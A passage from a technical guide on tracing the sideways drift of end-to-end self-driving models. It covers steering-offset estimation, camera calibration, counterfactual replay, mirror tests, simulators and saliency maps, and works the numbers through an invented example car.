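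A single reading is noisy, so the program uses a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against the current estimate. The initial uncertainty is very high, so the first measurement almost completely replaces the starting value. As the uncertainty shrinks, each new measurement counts for less. The uncertainty never reaches zero, because the program adds a little at every step in case the true offset changes. With Autoware's default settings and the speed above, each step eventually removes about a thousandth of the remaining error. At ten steps a second, the estimate takes about a minute and a half to adjust to most of a sudden change in the offset.

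The program skips measurements taken when the formula is unreliable, such as at very low speed, in sharp turns or during quick steering movements. By default it warns the user only when the offset exceeds 0.005 radians, or 0.29 degrees. The 0.1-degree offset in the example would raise no warning, so engineers should check the estimate itself.

openpilot's public code, in *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, estimates more quantities at once. From the speed, steering angle, turning rate and slope of the road, it calculates how strongly the car responds to steering and splits the offset in two. One part is lasting, like a sensor fault, and the other is brief, like the effect of a banked bend. comma.ai once measured a brief offset of almost four degrees at the steering wheel in a strongly banked bend. An estimator without this split could mistake a long banked bend for a sensor fault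 and steer wrongly on the next straight.

The code saves the lasting offset once a minute and starts the next drive from it. It discards the saved value if the device is moved to a different model of car, but not if it is moved to another car of the same model. In that second case the drive starts with the previous car's offset, so drift is best measured after the estimate settles.

These estimators depend on the gyroscope, which measures how fast the car is turning. At 14 m/s, a gyroscope error of 0.5 degrees per second looks the same as a steering offset of 0.1 degrees. At 28 m/s, the same error looks like an offset of only 0.05 degrees, while a real offset of 0.1 degrees stays the same. Engineers can therefore tell the two apart by comparing estimates at two speeds, or by reading the gyroscope while the car is parked.

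A jump in the estimate on one day suggests a repair or a knock to the suspension, and a slow rise over months suggests wear. If the estimate stays flat while the car's lateral offset grows, the steering sensor is probably not the cause.

### The angle of the camera

A camera that points slightly to one side can do more harm than any of the mechanical faults above. Turning it by one degree sideways, a rotation called yaw, shifts a point 30 metres ahead by

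30 × tan(1°) ≈ 0.52 metres

If the camera points one degree further right than the software assumes, everything appears one degree too far left and the car steers left. If the car steered only by the lane centre 30 metres ahead, it would settle 52 centimetres to the left, where its offset cancels the camera error and the lane centre looks straight ahead. A real model also uses the road close to the car, where the same angle shifts things by less, so its offset should be smaller. Like a faulty label, a yaw error moves the path that the model treats as correct, so steering back more strongly doesn't remove the offset.

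Roll, the rotation of the camera about its viewing direction, matters much less. If the camera sits 1.3 metres above the road, one degree of roll shifts the road ahead sideways by 1.3 × sin(1°), or about 2 centimetres, at any distance. According to the documentation in *selfdrive.locationd package*, openpilot assumes roll is zero and doesn't correct the image for it.

Software can find the yaw from the camera's motion. As thomasfermi explains in a guide to camera calibration, it tracks how the scene moves from frame to frame and calculates the camera's direction of travel. When the car drives straight and fast, that is also the car's forward direction, so any angle between it and the camera's viewing direction is a mounting error. openpilot uses this method, and its test suite checks that the calibration rejects data from low speeds and turns. To test for a calibration fault, engineers can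 compare the estimated yaw with the value the driving software is using, or turn the camera by a known angle and recalibrate. If the calibration works, the drift should return to what it was before the camera was turned.

Published experiments show that some networks depend heavily on camera position, but they provide little evidence about drift to one side. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) reports tests of several planners with the camera moved. Raising the camera by one metre increased the average path error of a planner called DiffusionDrive from 0.57 to 1.46 metres, while another planner, VAD, barely changed (0.72 to 0.73). The tests varied the camera's height, pitch and forward position but not its yaw (rotation to the left or right), and the error measure does not distinguish left from right.

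*MapLightning* (2026) describes tests on two networks that draw a map of the road from camera images. One network reads the camera positions and angles from a calibration file. Errors in the recorded angles cut its accuracy score on one dataset from 26.7 to 12.8, and errors in the recorded positions cut it to 7.5. The other network doesn't read the file, and its score stayed at 35.3. But the tests changed only the recorded numbers, not the images, so they could not have affected a network that ignores those numbers. Physically turning the cameras would have changed the images that both networks received.

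The lens can matter as much as the mounting. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulated tests of a miniature car using the same unchanged model with two different lenses. The car's average distance from the path was 35.6 centimetres with a 58-degree lens and 3.3 centimetres with a 120-degree lens.

### The controller and its delay

The controller converts the requested curvature into steering commands, and engineers can test it without a road. They feed it a series of curves to the left and then the mirror image of that series. A working controller should produce mirrored commands, so the two sets should average to zero, apart from any steering offset it is designed to correct.

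Replaying recorded inputs also reveals accidental changes to the software. Whenever someone changes openpilot's code, comma.ai runs the software's separate processes on logged inputs from real drives and compares the outputs with stored ones. If a drift appears after an update and these outputs haven't changed, the engineers can stop suspecting those processes. The test can't detect an old fault, because the stored outputs would contain it too.

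A delay between command and response usually makes the car weave on a straight road rather than settle on one side. *Adaptive Actuator Delay Compensation for a Vehicle Lateral Control System* (2023) lists oscillation and reduced stability as the common results of slow steering. In a bend, the delay makes the car turn in late. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, and in a bend with a radius of 100 metres it is then pointing 1.6 degrees too far towards the outside. On a commute with mostly left-hand bends, this could look like a drift to the right. Engineers can test for this by checking whether the offset changes sides in right-hand bends.

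The delay differs even between cars of the same model, as comma.ai noted in *openpilot 0.9.9*. That release introduced a program that learns the delay during driving, including the time taken by computing, the steering motor and the car's response. comma.ai first ran the program in shadow mode, where it recorded its estimates without affecting the steering. After checking the recorded data, the company let the estimates influence the steering in *openpilot 0.10*.

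### When driving conditions differ from training

A model can receive inputs unlike those it learned from even when every part of the car works correctly. comma.ai made one such mistake four times. Some of its models expected larger images than certain cameras supplied, so the software had to fill in a border. In one case the training software repeated the pixels at the edge of the image, while the software in the car used zeros, which appeared as a green band. Separate code prepared the images for training and for driving, and changes to one did not always reach the other.

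comma.ai described the result as worse model outputs in general, and did not link it to a pull to one side. A border on only one side of the image could plausibly cause such a pull, since the model would receive unfamiliar pixels on that side alone. The test is simple. Engineers run the same recorded frame through both versions of the code and compare, number by number, what reaches the network.

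Another of comma.ai's bugs came from a change of hardware. In 2019 its devices used OnePlus phones, whose camera lenses sit on springs and shift when the car accelerates or brakes, so its software applied a force to keep the lens in focus. When the company switched to phones made by LeEco, it kept this correction without retesting it. The new phones didn't need the correction, and it blurred the image. A fault like this is easy to miss in a parked car, so engineers should compare image sharpness during braking and at steady speed.

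Speed can also take a model outside its training. Roosild (2022), in *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*, trained toy cars on an indoor track at the University of Tartu. One set of recordings came from fast laps of about 15 seconds and another from slow laps of about 24 seconds. Some models steered by a single image and others by three consecutive images. Roosild then let each model drive 20 laps at each speed and counted how often the car hit a wall and could not continue:

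| Model input | Training speed | Interventions at training speed | Interventions at the other speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Fast | 2 | 16 |
| One image | Slow | 0 | 10 |
| Three images | Fast | 8 | 19 |
| Three images | Slow | 0 | 20 |

The single-image model trained on slow laps turned too late at high speed and hit the outer wall, while the one trained on fast laps turned too early at low speed and hit the inside corner. Both had learned to allow for the delay in the car's steering, but the car travels farther during that delay at higher speed. The track had five left turns for every right turn, so turning late would have put the car mostly to the right of its path. On such a route, engineers could mistake a mismatch between training and driving speeds for a drift to one side.

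Tests on recordings did not fully show how speed affected the models' driving. The three-image model trained on fast laps had almost the same average steering error on fast recordings (0.0612) as on slow ones (0.0614), but it needed more than twice as many interventions when driving slowly as when driving fast.

Developers often test new models at low speed for safety. In *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance*, Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024) warn that this can make developers misjudge a model. They also reduced the effect of computing delays by adjusting the training labels to allow for them. Their experiments used small cars with limited computers, so the effects may be quite different in size on a full-sized car. Engineers can check for an effect of speed by repeating a drive at the speeds common in the training data.

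### Drift at one place

Some cars drift only at one spot, which a map of the offsets shows better than an average. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X with its driver-assistance system engaged crashed into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the car had moved left into the paved area between the main lanes and a left exit (*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, 2020).

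The car had steered towards the same spot four days before the crash and also several weeks before it, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020). GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* reports that on the earlier trip, on 27 February, the system turned the steering wheel 6 degrees towards the dividing area. Two seconds later the wheel turned 1.3 degrees the other way.

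Investigators could not establish exactly why the car steered left. They thought that faded lane lines, bright sunshine and a vehicle ahead had probably combined to cause it, according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. Video might have settled the question, but The Almanac reported that the crash had damaged the car's computer too badly for investigators to recover the video. Engineers who notice a repeated swerve at one place should therefore save the video and photograph the road before a crew repaints it. They can then drive past in another car, in different light and with no vehicle ahead. They should do these drives on a test track or with a safety driver ready to take over.

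People can also alter a road on purpose. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) showed that a manipulation disguised as ordinary dirt could lead a production lane-centring system out of its lane. In simulation, it caused collisions even when automatic emergency braking was active. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) proposed using the system's uncertainty as a defence, since such manipulation typically produces abnormal perception results. Both papers concern systems from several years ago. Location is the main clue in a drift investigation, because tampering with one stretch of road can't explain drift across a whole city, although a trigger planted in the training data could.

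### One symptom with several causes

Engineers may also be looking for a single cause when there are several. Zoox, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software of 332 vehicles in December 2025 because its taxis had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. According to Zoox's filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025), the investigation began on 26 August, when a taxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December the company had found 62 unnecessary crossings, none of which had led to a collision.

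Zoox attributed the crossings to three causes: its software had mislabelled double-parked vehicles, the route had changed unexpectedly, and some vehicles had made clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on 7 November fixed only part of the problem, and Zoox installed a second on 19 December. Zoox did not say how many crossings each cause explained.

A count of lane crossings would combine all three, so the first update might have looked like a partial fix for a single fault. Sorting the events by circumstance before counting them is better. These crossings weren't a steady drift, but a steady drift can also have more than one cause. If a car has both a steering offset and a turned camera, realigning the camera removes only part of the drift, and engineers may wrongly conclude that the camera wasn't a cause.

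### Swapping the car and the model

In a swap test, engineers run the same model in another car, then run another model in the original car, and see which change removes the drift. The logic is the same as exchanging tyres to find out whether one of them is causing a pull. The road, direction, time of day and speed should stay the same across the tests.

| Same model, another car | Another model, same car | Where to look |
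|---|---|---|
| Drift | No drift | The model, or the way the software prepares its input |
| No drift | Drift | The car or its camera |
| No drift | No drift | A combination, such as a model that is sensitive to this car's camera angle |
| Drift | Drift | The road, the measurement, or a fault that both cars or both models share |

The last row is easy to misread because two models trained on the same faulty labels can both drift, and two cars from the same batch can have the same crooked camera bracket. A much older model or a car from another batch makes a better comparison.

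For the invented car, engineers borrow a second car of the same type and make 16 dusk drives on the same commute. The second car averages 0.19 metres to the left. They then install an older driving model in the original car, leave the rest of the software unchanged, and check that the model receives images in the format it was trained on. Over 16 more dusk drives, the original car averages 0.03 metres to the left. The standard deviation between drives is 0.18 metres, so each of these averages has a standard error of 0.045 metres. The second car's average is more than four standard errors from zero, and the older model's average is more than three standard errors below the original 0.21 metres.

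The drift appears in the second car when it runs the current model and almost disappears from the first car when that model is removed. A crooked bracket in both cars is also unlikely, because it would push them off centre at midday too. The engineers can now concentrate on how the current model responds to the scenes on that commute at dusk.

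## Replaying drives with one thing changed

The swap test traced the invented car's drift to the current driving model, but not to any particular feature of the dusk commute. Driving the route again is a slow way to find that feature, because the light, traffic and road surface change from one evening to the next. Engineers can instead run the model repeatedly on a recording, changing one feature while keeping everything else the same, and compare the steering. This is called counterfactual replay.

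### Reproducing the fault from the log

Before changing anything, engineers have to make the model repeat what it did in the car. They feed the logged inputs to the same version of the model and compare its output with the logged output. Besides images, the inputs may include the car's speed and recent motion, a navigation command and the calibrated camera angles. Many models also carry information forward from earlier frames, so the replay has to start several seconds before the moment the engineers want to study.

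If the two outputs don't match, the engineers need to find out why. The log may hold compressed video, whose pixels differ slightly from those the model received. The replay may also prepare the images differently than the car did. For example, comma.ai's separate training and driving code handled image borders differently. But if the car steered left and the replay steers straight from the same raw images, the fault is probably in the software that prepared the images in the car.

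The engineers then run the same input several times. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits of the result. Planners that use diffusion or flow matching can vary far more, because they start from random noise and refine it into a path. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), these are now the main kind of planner in end-to-end driving. Engineers can use the same starting noise in every run, or average over many runs and ignore any edit whose effect is smaller than the variation between identical runs.

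Once the engineers have reproduced the drift, they should switch to recordings of human driving, because the drifting car's own corrections hide the bias.

### Editing the scene

For the invented car, the engineers collect 20 recordings of a person driving the commute at dusk and 20 at midday. They run the current model on all of them, then repeat the runs with one feature edited. Left is positive, as before:

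| Recordings | Edit | Average curvature error (per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Dusk | None | +0.0010 |
| Dusk | Oncoming headlights dimmed | +0.0010 |
| Dusk | Road surface brightened to its midday level | +0.0009 |
| Dusk | Sky recoloured to match midday | +0.0003 |
| Midday | None | +0.0001 |
| Midday | Sky recoloured to match dusk | +0.0008 |

With the correction strength assumed earlier, 0.005, an error of 0.0010 would leave the car 20 centimetres to the left, close to the 21 centimetres measured at dusk. Recolouring the sky reduces the error by 0.0007, which is most of it. The engineers compare each edited recording with its own original, so differences between drives cancel. If the change varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 0.0004, the average change has a standard error of about 0.0001, far smaller than the drop.

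Adding a dusk sky to midday images helps the engineers check whether the steering changes only because a clumsy edit made the images unlike those the network learned from. Such a disturbance is unlikely to reduce the error when they remove the dusk sky and increase it when they add one. They can also recolour the midday sky a slightly different midday blue, which should change almost nothing. The remaining 0.0003 may come from imperfect recolouring or from another feature. Some features may matter only in combination, so the engineers should also try pairs of edits.

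Engineers should also check that the feature reaches the network. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes cropping the camera image at the horizon because the sky has little bearing on driving. A model with that input can't respond to the sky itself, only to its effect on the colour and brightness of the road.

Where a feature appears can matter as much as its colour. Bojarski and colleagues recall DAVE, a 50-centimetre robot car from a project that began in 2003. A neural network steered the car, which seemed to drive towards the sun whenever the sun was low. Engineers could test for that fault by moving the sun from one side of the image to the other and checking whether the steering follows it.

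Researchers have automated such tests. DeepXplore (2017) ran several networks trained for the same task and searched for changes, such as different lighting, that made them disagree. DeepTest (2018) added artificial rain, fog and blur to road images and flagged the images where the steering angle changed by more than a set tolerance. Both rely on the idea that fog or a darker sky doesn't change where the road goes, so the steering should stay nearly the same. Engineers can check this without knowing the exact correct angle. To study drift, they also need to record whether the steering moved left or right.

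In all these tests, a person chooses the edit to answer a particular question. Some explanation methods generate altered images automatically instead.

### The mirror test

Another edit needs no guess about the cause. If engineers flip an image left to right, a road that bends left now bends right, and a model without a preferred side should output the same curvature with the opposite sign. Any preference is what remains when they average the two outputs:

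bias = ½ [f(x) + f(mirrored x)]

where f(x) is the curvature the model outputs for image x. Suppose that on one dusk frame the invented car's model outputs +0.0030 per metre, and on the mirrored frame −0.0018. Then

bias = ½ (0.0030 − 0.0018) = +0.0006 per metre

The model responds to the bend by steering with a curvature of 0.0024 per metre, which reverses direction when the image is mirrored. In both cases, it also adds 0.0006 per metre to the left. That bias alone would leave the car about 12 centimetres to the left. One frame is weak evidence, so engineers average over many drives.

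The result also narrows down the cause. Mirroring a dusk sky doesn't change its colour, so a pull that depends on colour stays on the same side after the flip and counts as bias. A pull towards the sun switches sides with the sun and cancels out, so this test would have missed DAVE's apparent fault, however strong it was. Mirroring can reveal a constant lean or a response to overall colour and brightness, but engineers need other edits to test for cues that lie on one side of the scene.

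The flip has to include every input. Engineers must reverse the sign of the turning rate and of the camera's yaw and roll, swap the left and right cameras, and change a "left" navigation command to "right". They also mirror the whole stretch of video, not just the last image, because the model's memory has to come from mirrored frames too.

The side of the road traffic drives on is harder to deal with. A mirrored image from Germany looks like a British road with German cars and backwards signs. A model that has only learned from right-hand traffic may correctly keep to the right of an unmarked road, then also keep right in the mirrored scene, where it faces oncoming traffic. The formula would count this as a bias to the right, although the model drives correctly on every real road it is meant for. The habit of keeping right could also cancel out a real drift to the left, hiding it from the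 result.

Engineers can avoid this problem by using scenes that still make sense after the flip, such as the middle lane of a one-way road with similar lanes on either side. They can also compare conditions. For example, the invented car's average mirror bias might be +0.0011 at dusk and +0.0002 at midday on the same road. The habit of keeping right should affect both about equally, so the difference of 0.0009 comes from the dusk scenes. This matches the difference in average curvature error between dusk and midday, and suggests that the colour or brightness of the sky matters more than which side is brightest.

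### Moving objects instead of pixels

Photographs are difficult to edit cleanly. If engineers erase a parked car, they must also invent the road behind it and remove its shadow and reflections. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) avoids this problem by studying a planner that doesn't use images. The planner receives a simple map of the road and a list of the objects around the car, with each object's position, size, orientation and speed. Engineers can therefore move a car in the scene by changing a few numbers.

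They trained the planner in the CARLA simulator on about 500,000 samples from a rule-based program that served as the expert driver. The planner scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. The best camera- or lidar-based model in their comparison scored 86.8.

The edits nevertheless showed that the planner followed crude rules. When the researchers moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the planned path still swerved as if the car's lane were blocked. The path also changed when they moved the site to the right of the car's lane. When they left the warning sign in the car's lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner didn't react. It had learned to respond to cones with a fixed manoeuvre instead of working out which part of the road was blocked. Gerstenecker and colleagues blame the training scenes, in which obstacles varied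 so little that the fixed manoeuvre worked just as well.

In the most informative edit, the researchers rotated the car itself in steps and left everything else unchanged. They used four scenes in which an obstacle blocked the lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass, so the right choice was to wait. In all four, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving when the car was rotated by about 10 to 15 degrees.

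This behaviour comes from the expert program, which began to turn out of its lane only when the road was clear, and from the training data, which included only drives that ended well. In those recordings, a car at an angle to its lane always had a clear road ahead, so its angle predicted that it was safe to go. Gerstenecker and colleagues had added shifted and rotated examples to the training data, which weakened this shortcut but didn't remove it.

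Two more edits gave similar results. In a scene with a parked car about to pull out, the planner correctly slowed as the distance to the car shrank, but when the researchers placed the car less than 6 metres away, the planner planned to drive into it at 36 km/h. In a scene with a pedestrian, raising only the speed limit moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian. The planner had no input for its own speed and apparently used a high limit as a sign that it was moving fast and needed a longer distance to stop.

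None of these faults is a steady drift, and the rotation shortcut would hardly affect a slowly drifting car. With the 0.1-degree steering bias used earlier, a car would point less than 4 degrees off its path after 100 metres, even without correction. The experiments are still relevant because they show that a planner can score well while responding to something irrelevant, and that changing one number can expose this.

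Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that the planner received perfect information about its surroundings, that all tests took place in simulation, and that some of the faults may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to this expert program. They still expect most of the faults to appear in camera-based models trained in CARLA, because the cause lies in the data and the expert rather than in the planner's input. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and it doesn't extend to models trained on real roads.

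### How well recordings predict driving

All the edits so far can run as open-loop tests, which show what changes the steering but not where the car ends up. For that, engineers need a closed-loop test, either in a simulator that artists and programmers built by hand or in a scene that software rebuilds from a recording. Each method has its own blind spots:

| Method | What it measures well | What it can miss |
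|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | The effect of one edit on the steering output, on real images | Errors that build up, and weak recovery from an off-centre position |
| Closed-loop test in a hand-built simulator | The resting offset and the recovery | Faults that depend on real glare, road texture or camera defects |
| Closed-loop test in a rebuilt scene | The resting offset on nearly real images | Faults that appear far from the recorded path, where the images get worse |

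Codevilla and colleagues compared the first two methods in 2018. The weak correlation of 0.39 between squared steering error and successful driving came from forward-facing camera images recorded while the expert drove normally. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included steering disturbances that the expert had to correct, and to 0.77 when they included two more cameras, turned 30 degrees to the left and right. The added recordings contained views like those from a car that has strayed. The researchers concluded that test data should include recoveries, although almost all their evidence came from one simulator and from networks that are small by current standards.

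More recent planners show the same gap. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected other researchers' published results for planners tested both ways. For seven of them, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between the error of the planned path and the driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving. The seven pairs of values it lists give an even weaker correlation, about −0.14. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which used scenes rebuilt from real traffic, the planner VAD had the smallest path error, but UniAD drove best. The planner with the largest error also drove worst, so path error can at least identify very bad models.

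Better open-loop scores come closer to predicting closed-loop driving. NAVSIM, a widely used test, checks whether a single four-second planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop driving. One planner still dropped from third place to fifth because it was so cautious that it lost points for driving too slowly. The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only eight planners and on results from different papers. The NAVSIM score is also of limited use in investigating drift because it doesn't distinguish left from right.

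Open-loop results are more reliable when the models being compared are closely related. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report, studied one family of models trained with increasing amounts of computing power. Closed-loop failures fell along a curve similar to that of the open-loop error. Earlier studies had found little connection between the two, but the report notes that they compared different kinds of model. The result is encouraging for engineers who compare successive versions of one driving model, though the report counted failures and did not measure offsets.

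More realistic images and more frequent replanning don't by themselves close the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* found a large gap for diffusion and flow-matching planners even in photorealistic simulators, and *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that replanning more often did not necessarily help. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts. For drift, engineers can use replay to identify the feature that biases the steering, and a closed-loop test to measure the resulting offset in centimetres.

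### Rebuilding the scene around the car

Rebuilding the scene from a real recording lets the model steer through it. When the simulated car moves half a metre to the left, software has to produce the image a camera would have taken from there.

Nvidia's early tool for this, the Augmented Resimulator, warped the nearest recorded image as if everything below the horizon were flat. This kept lane markings roughly right but made poles and other upright objects slant. If the simulated car strayed too far from the recorded path, the software put it back in the middle of the road. The tool couldn't change the time of day.

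For some time, networks that did better in the Resimulator also drove better on the road. Then, in mid-2019, the simulated distance between failures kept rising while real driving became less stable. The engineers got their first hint of the cause when networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in the Resimulator. Recordings of human lane changes had slipped into the test set, and the networks followed the human's path because they had learned to steer towards the position where the image was least distorted. Nvidia had used the same warping to create training images, so the distortion had also reliably shown the networks where to steer during training, but it was absent on the road.

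To measure this effect, Nvidia recorded the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey twice, once with the driver keeping close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. A network that steers by the road should drive in the same place in both rebuilt scenes. The score is

score = ½ |(y_L − y_avg) / h_L + (y_R − y_avg) / h_R| × 100%

where h_L and h_R are the human driver's average offsets in the left and right recordings, y_L and y_R are the network's offsets in the corresponding scenes, and y_avg is the average of y_L and y_R. A network that ignores the distortion scores 0%, and one that copies the human exactly scores 100%. Nvidia's networks often scored above 50%. After the engineers trained them to follow lane centres marked by people, instead of the path the human had driven, the scores fell below 5% and the cars drove well again.

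The same two recordings can measure drift. Suppose the human drove 0.5 metres to the left and then 0.5 metres to the right, and the network settles at +0.30 and −0.10 metres. The average, y_avg, is +0.10, so the network drifts 10 centimetres to the left. The score is ½ × (0.20/0.5 + 0.20/0.5), or 40%, so the network also follows the distortion. A single recording with the driver on the left would have shown a drift of 30 centimetres, three times the actual drift.

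Newer tools rebuild the scene in three dimensions. The most common method, Gaussian splatting, represents it as a very large number of small, soft-edged, coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs' position, shape and colour until images drawn from them match the recorded ones. It can then draw the scene from another viewpoint.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, used it to create views at half-metre intervals, up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's path. They scored planners on the original image and these shifted views, giving most weight to the views nearest to where the planner was heading. Across 83 planners, these scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. The closed-loop scores came from another simulator, and the researchers make no claim about driving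 on real roads.

Their public ranking shows how much tests on ordinary recordings can miss. The eight best learned planners scored between 94 and 96 out of 100 for lane keeping from the recorded position, but only between 45 and 60 from the shifted views. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a car that starts 2 metres off centre needs time to return. But a planner that steers back weakly would also lose points, and the resting offset calculation shows that a weak correction turns a small bias into a large drift.

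Cao and colleagues also tested whether rendering affects a model. They showed photographs to a planner trained only on real images, then showed it rendered images of the same scenes from the same position. Its score for recognizing roads, walkways and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, while its planning score hardly changed, from 62.3 to 61.0. In a drift investigation, engineers should repeat this check with signed curvature. If the rendered images alone move the output by 0.0005 to the left, the simulated car will settle 10 centimetres too far left, and a general planning score might not show it.

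*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that when the car moves too far from the recorded path, details blur, objects leave ghost images or disappear, and shapes float in the air. OmniDreams instead uses a network to generate the video from a first image, a text description and a simple map of the lanes and vehicles. Engineers can change the description from midday to dusk, and the road layout and distant background stay visually stable. The invented car can therefore drive the same stretch at midday and at dusk, which neither replay nor Gaussian splatting alone allows.

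A generated scene can look right and still be too inaccurate for measuring a drift of 20 centimetres. When Nvidia ran lane-detection software on the generated videos, distant lane lines were typically off sideways by about 31 centimetres, though part of that error may come from the detector. Random errors would average out, but the published figure doesn't show whether the errors favour one side. Quality also declines during a drive. In 20-second drives, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real video, where lower is better, rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

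The four-camera version generates 16 frames at once, about half a second of video, and the simulator keeps the car on its planned path until the next batch. At 50 km/h the car covers more than 7 metres in that time, so it may respond to an error later than a real car would, and this delay could make it weave.

To check whether the simulated images are causing a drift, engineers can run the same driving model with the same traffic, physics and starting positions and change only the software that produces the images, as Nvidia did when it compared simulators. If the drift appears with only one image source, one of the two sources is distorting the result. Engineers can also rebuild the real route. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns recorded drives into CARLA scenes drawn with Gaussian splatting. In these scenes, a camera-based driving model behaved more as it had in reality than it did in plain CARLA,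 although the evaluation covered only one urban scenario.

### A simulator that left out the car's pitch

A simulation needs realistic car motion as well as realistic pictures. comma.ai discovered this through a speed-control fault in a new mode where the driving model chose the speed as well as the path. The model kept whatever speed it started with instead of settling at a sensible highway speed, and could drive at 55 mph indefinitely on an empty highway.

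comma.ai trains its models in a simulator that takes changes in the camera's position and orientation as input, rather than acceleration and steering. In a real car the nose dips under braking and rises under acceleration, a rotation called pitch. Nothing in the simulator enforced that connection. The engineers had noticed that the model only learned to brake and accelerate if they added a lot of random pitch to the simulation, and this led them to the missing link. comma.ai concluded that a model training in the simulator could exploit the unrealistic motion.

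The company then made the simulated car pitch realistically and repeated its test of whether the model reached a good speed. The model succeeded in two of six runs, compared with none of nine before the change. With so few runs, the improvement could be due to chance. If the change had made no difference and two of the fifteen runs had succeeded by luck, both would have been among the last six about one time in seven. The physical explanation makes the result more convincing than the count alone, but four of the six runs still failed, so the missing pitch was probably not the only cause.

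The fault concerned speed, and comma.ai reported no effect on steering. A similar gap could affect steering, though. A real car leans towards the outside of a bend, and if a simulator left out that lean, a model might learn to judge bends from images that no real camera produces. Testing the model in the same simulator would not reveal the problem. Similarly, the networks that scored best in Nvidia's Resimulator had learned from the same distortion. Engineers should therefore confirm a simulated drift, or its absence, in a simulator that was not used to train the model, and then on a real road with a safety driver.

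## Saliency maps and other explanations of what the network responded to

Engineers can use replay to test whether a cue, such as the colour of the sky, affects the steering, but they have to suspect that cue first. Explanation methods aim to narrow down the possible cues by showing which parts of the input influenced the steering. Many produce a saliency map, an image marking the pixels estimated to have influenced the model's output.

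### How to make a saliency map for steering

A saliency map explains a single number, so engineers first have to choose which number to explain. If the model outputs a curvature f(x) for an image x, they can use that. If it outputs a path, they can use the path's sideways position two seconds ahead. For a planner that scores candidate paths, a good choice is the score difference between a path further left and one further right.

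The simplest kind of map uses the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter:

gradient at pixel i = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A colour image has three such values per pixel. The software works backwards from the output through the network's layers and obtains the gradient for every pixel in one pass.

The gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, so it can miss a cue that already has its full effect. Suppose that as the sky changes from its midday colour to its dusk colour, a model's leftward curvature rises by 0.0007 over the first half of the change and then stays constant. At full dusk the gradient is zero because a slightly different tint would not change the steering, even though the dusk tint is causing the whole 0.0007 increase.

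Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, solves this by comparing the image with a baseline image x′, such as a plain grey one. The contribution of pixel i is

contributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the real image. The integral is the average gradient along the way. In the sky example, with the midday sky as the baseline, the gradient is 0.0014 for the first half and zero for the second. The average is 0.0007, the correct effect. In practice, the software averages the gradients of perhaps 50 blended images.

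The contributions of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), so engineers can check the calculation. If the model outputs a curvature of 0.0003 to the left even for the grey baseline, the map doesn't show that part of the bias, because the contributions only account for the change from the baseline output.

Engineers can use masking without access to the inside of the network. They cover part of the image with a plain patch, run the model again and record the change in curvature, then move the patch and repeat. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels takes 128 runs to cover an image of 512 by 256 pixels. The patch is itself an unfamiliar object, so it helps to try several fill colours. Masking can also miss a cue that is present in many places. If the sky fills 51 of the 128 positions and half of its tint is enough for the full effect, covering any one position won't change the curvature.

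### Keeping left and right apart

Curvature is positive to the left, so with integrated gradients and masking, a positive contribution pushes the car left and a negative one pushes it right. A positive plain gradient means only that brightening the pixel would steer the car further left. Many saliency methods discard the sign and show only the strength of the influence. That can hide a drift, because even a model without drift has strong influences in both directions that nearly cancel.

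For the invented car, engineers compute integrated gradients on straight stretches of the dusk recordings. Their baseline is a grey image for which this model outputs zero curvature. They then add up the contributions in each part of the scene:

| Part of the scene | Push to the left | Push to the right | Sum (per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings and road edges | 0.0061 | 0.0059 | +0.0002 |
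| Other vehicles | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | +0.0007 |
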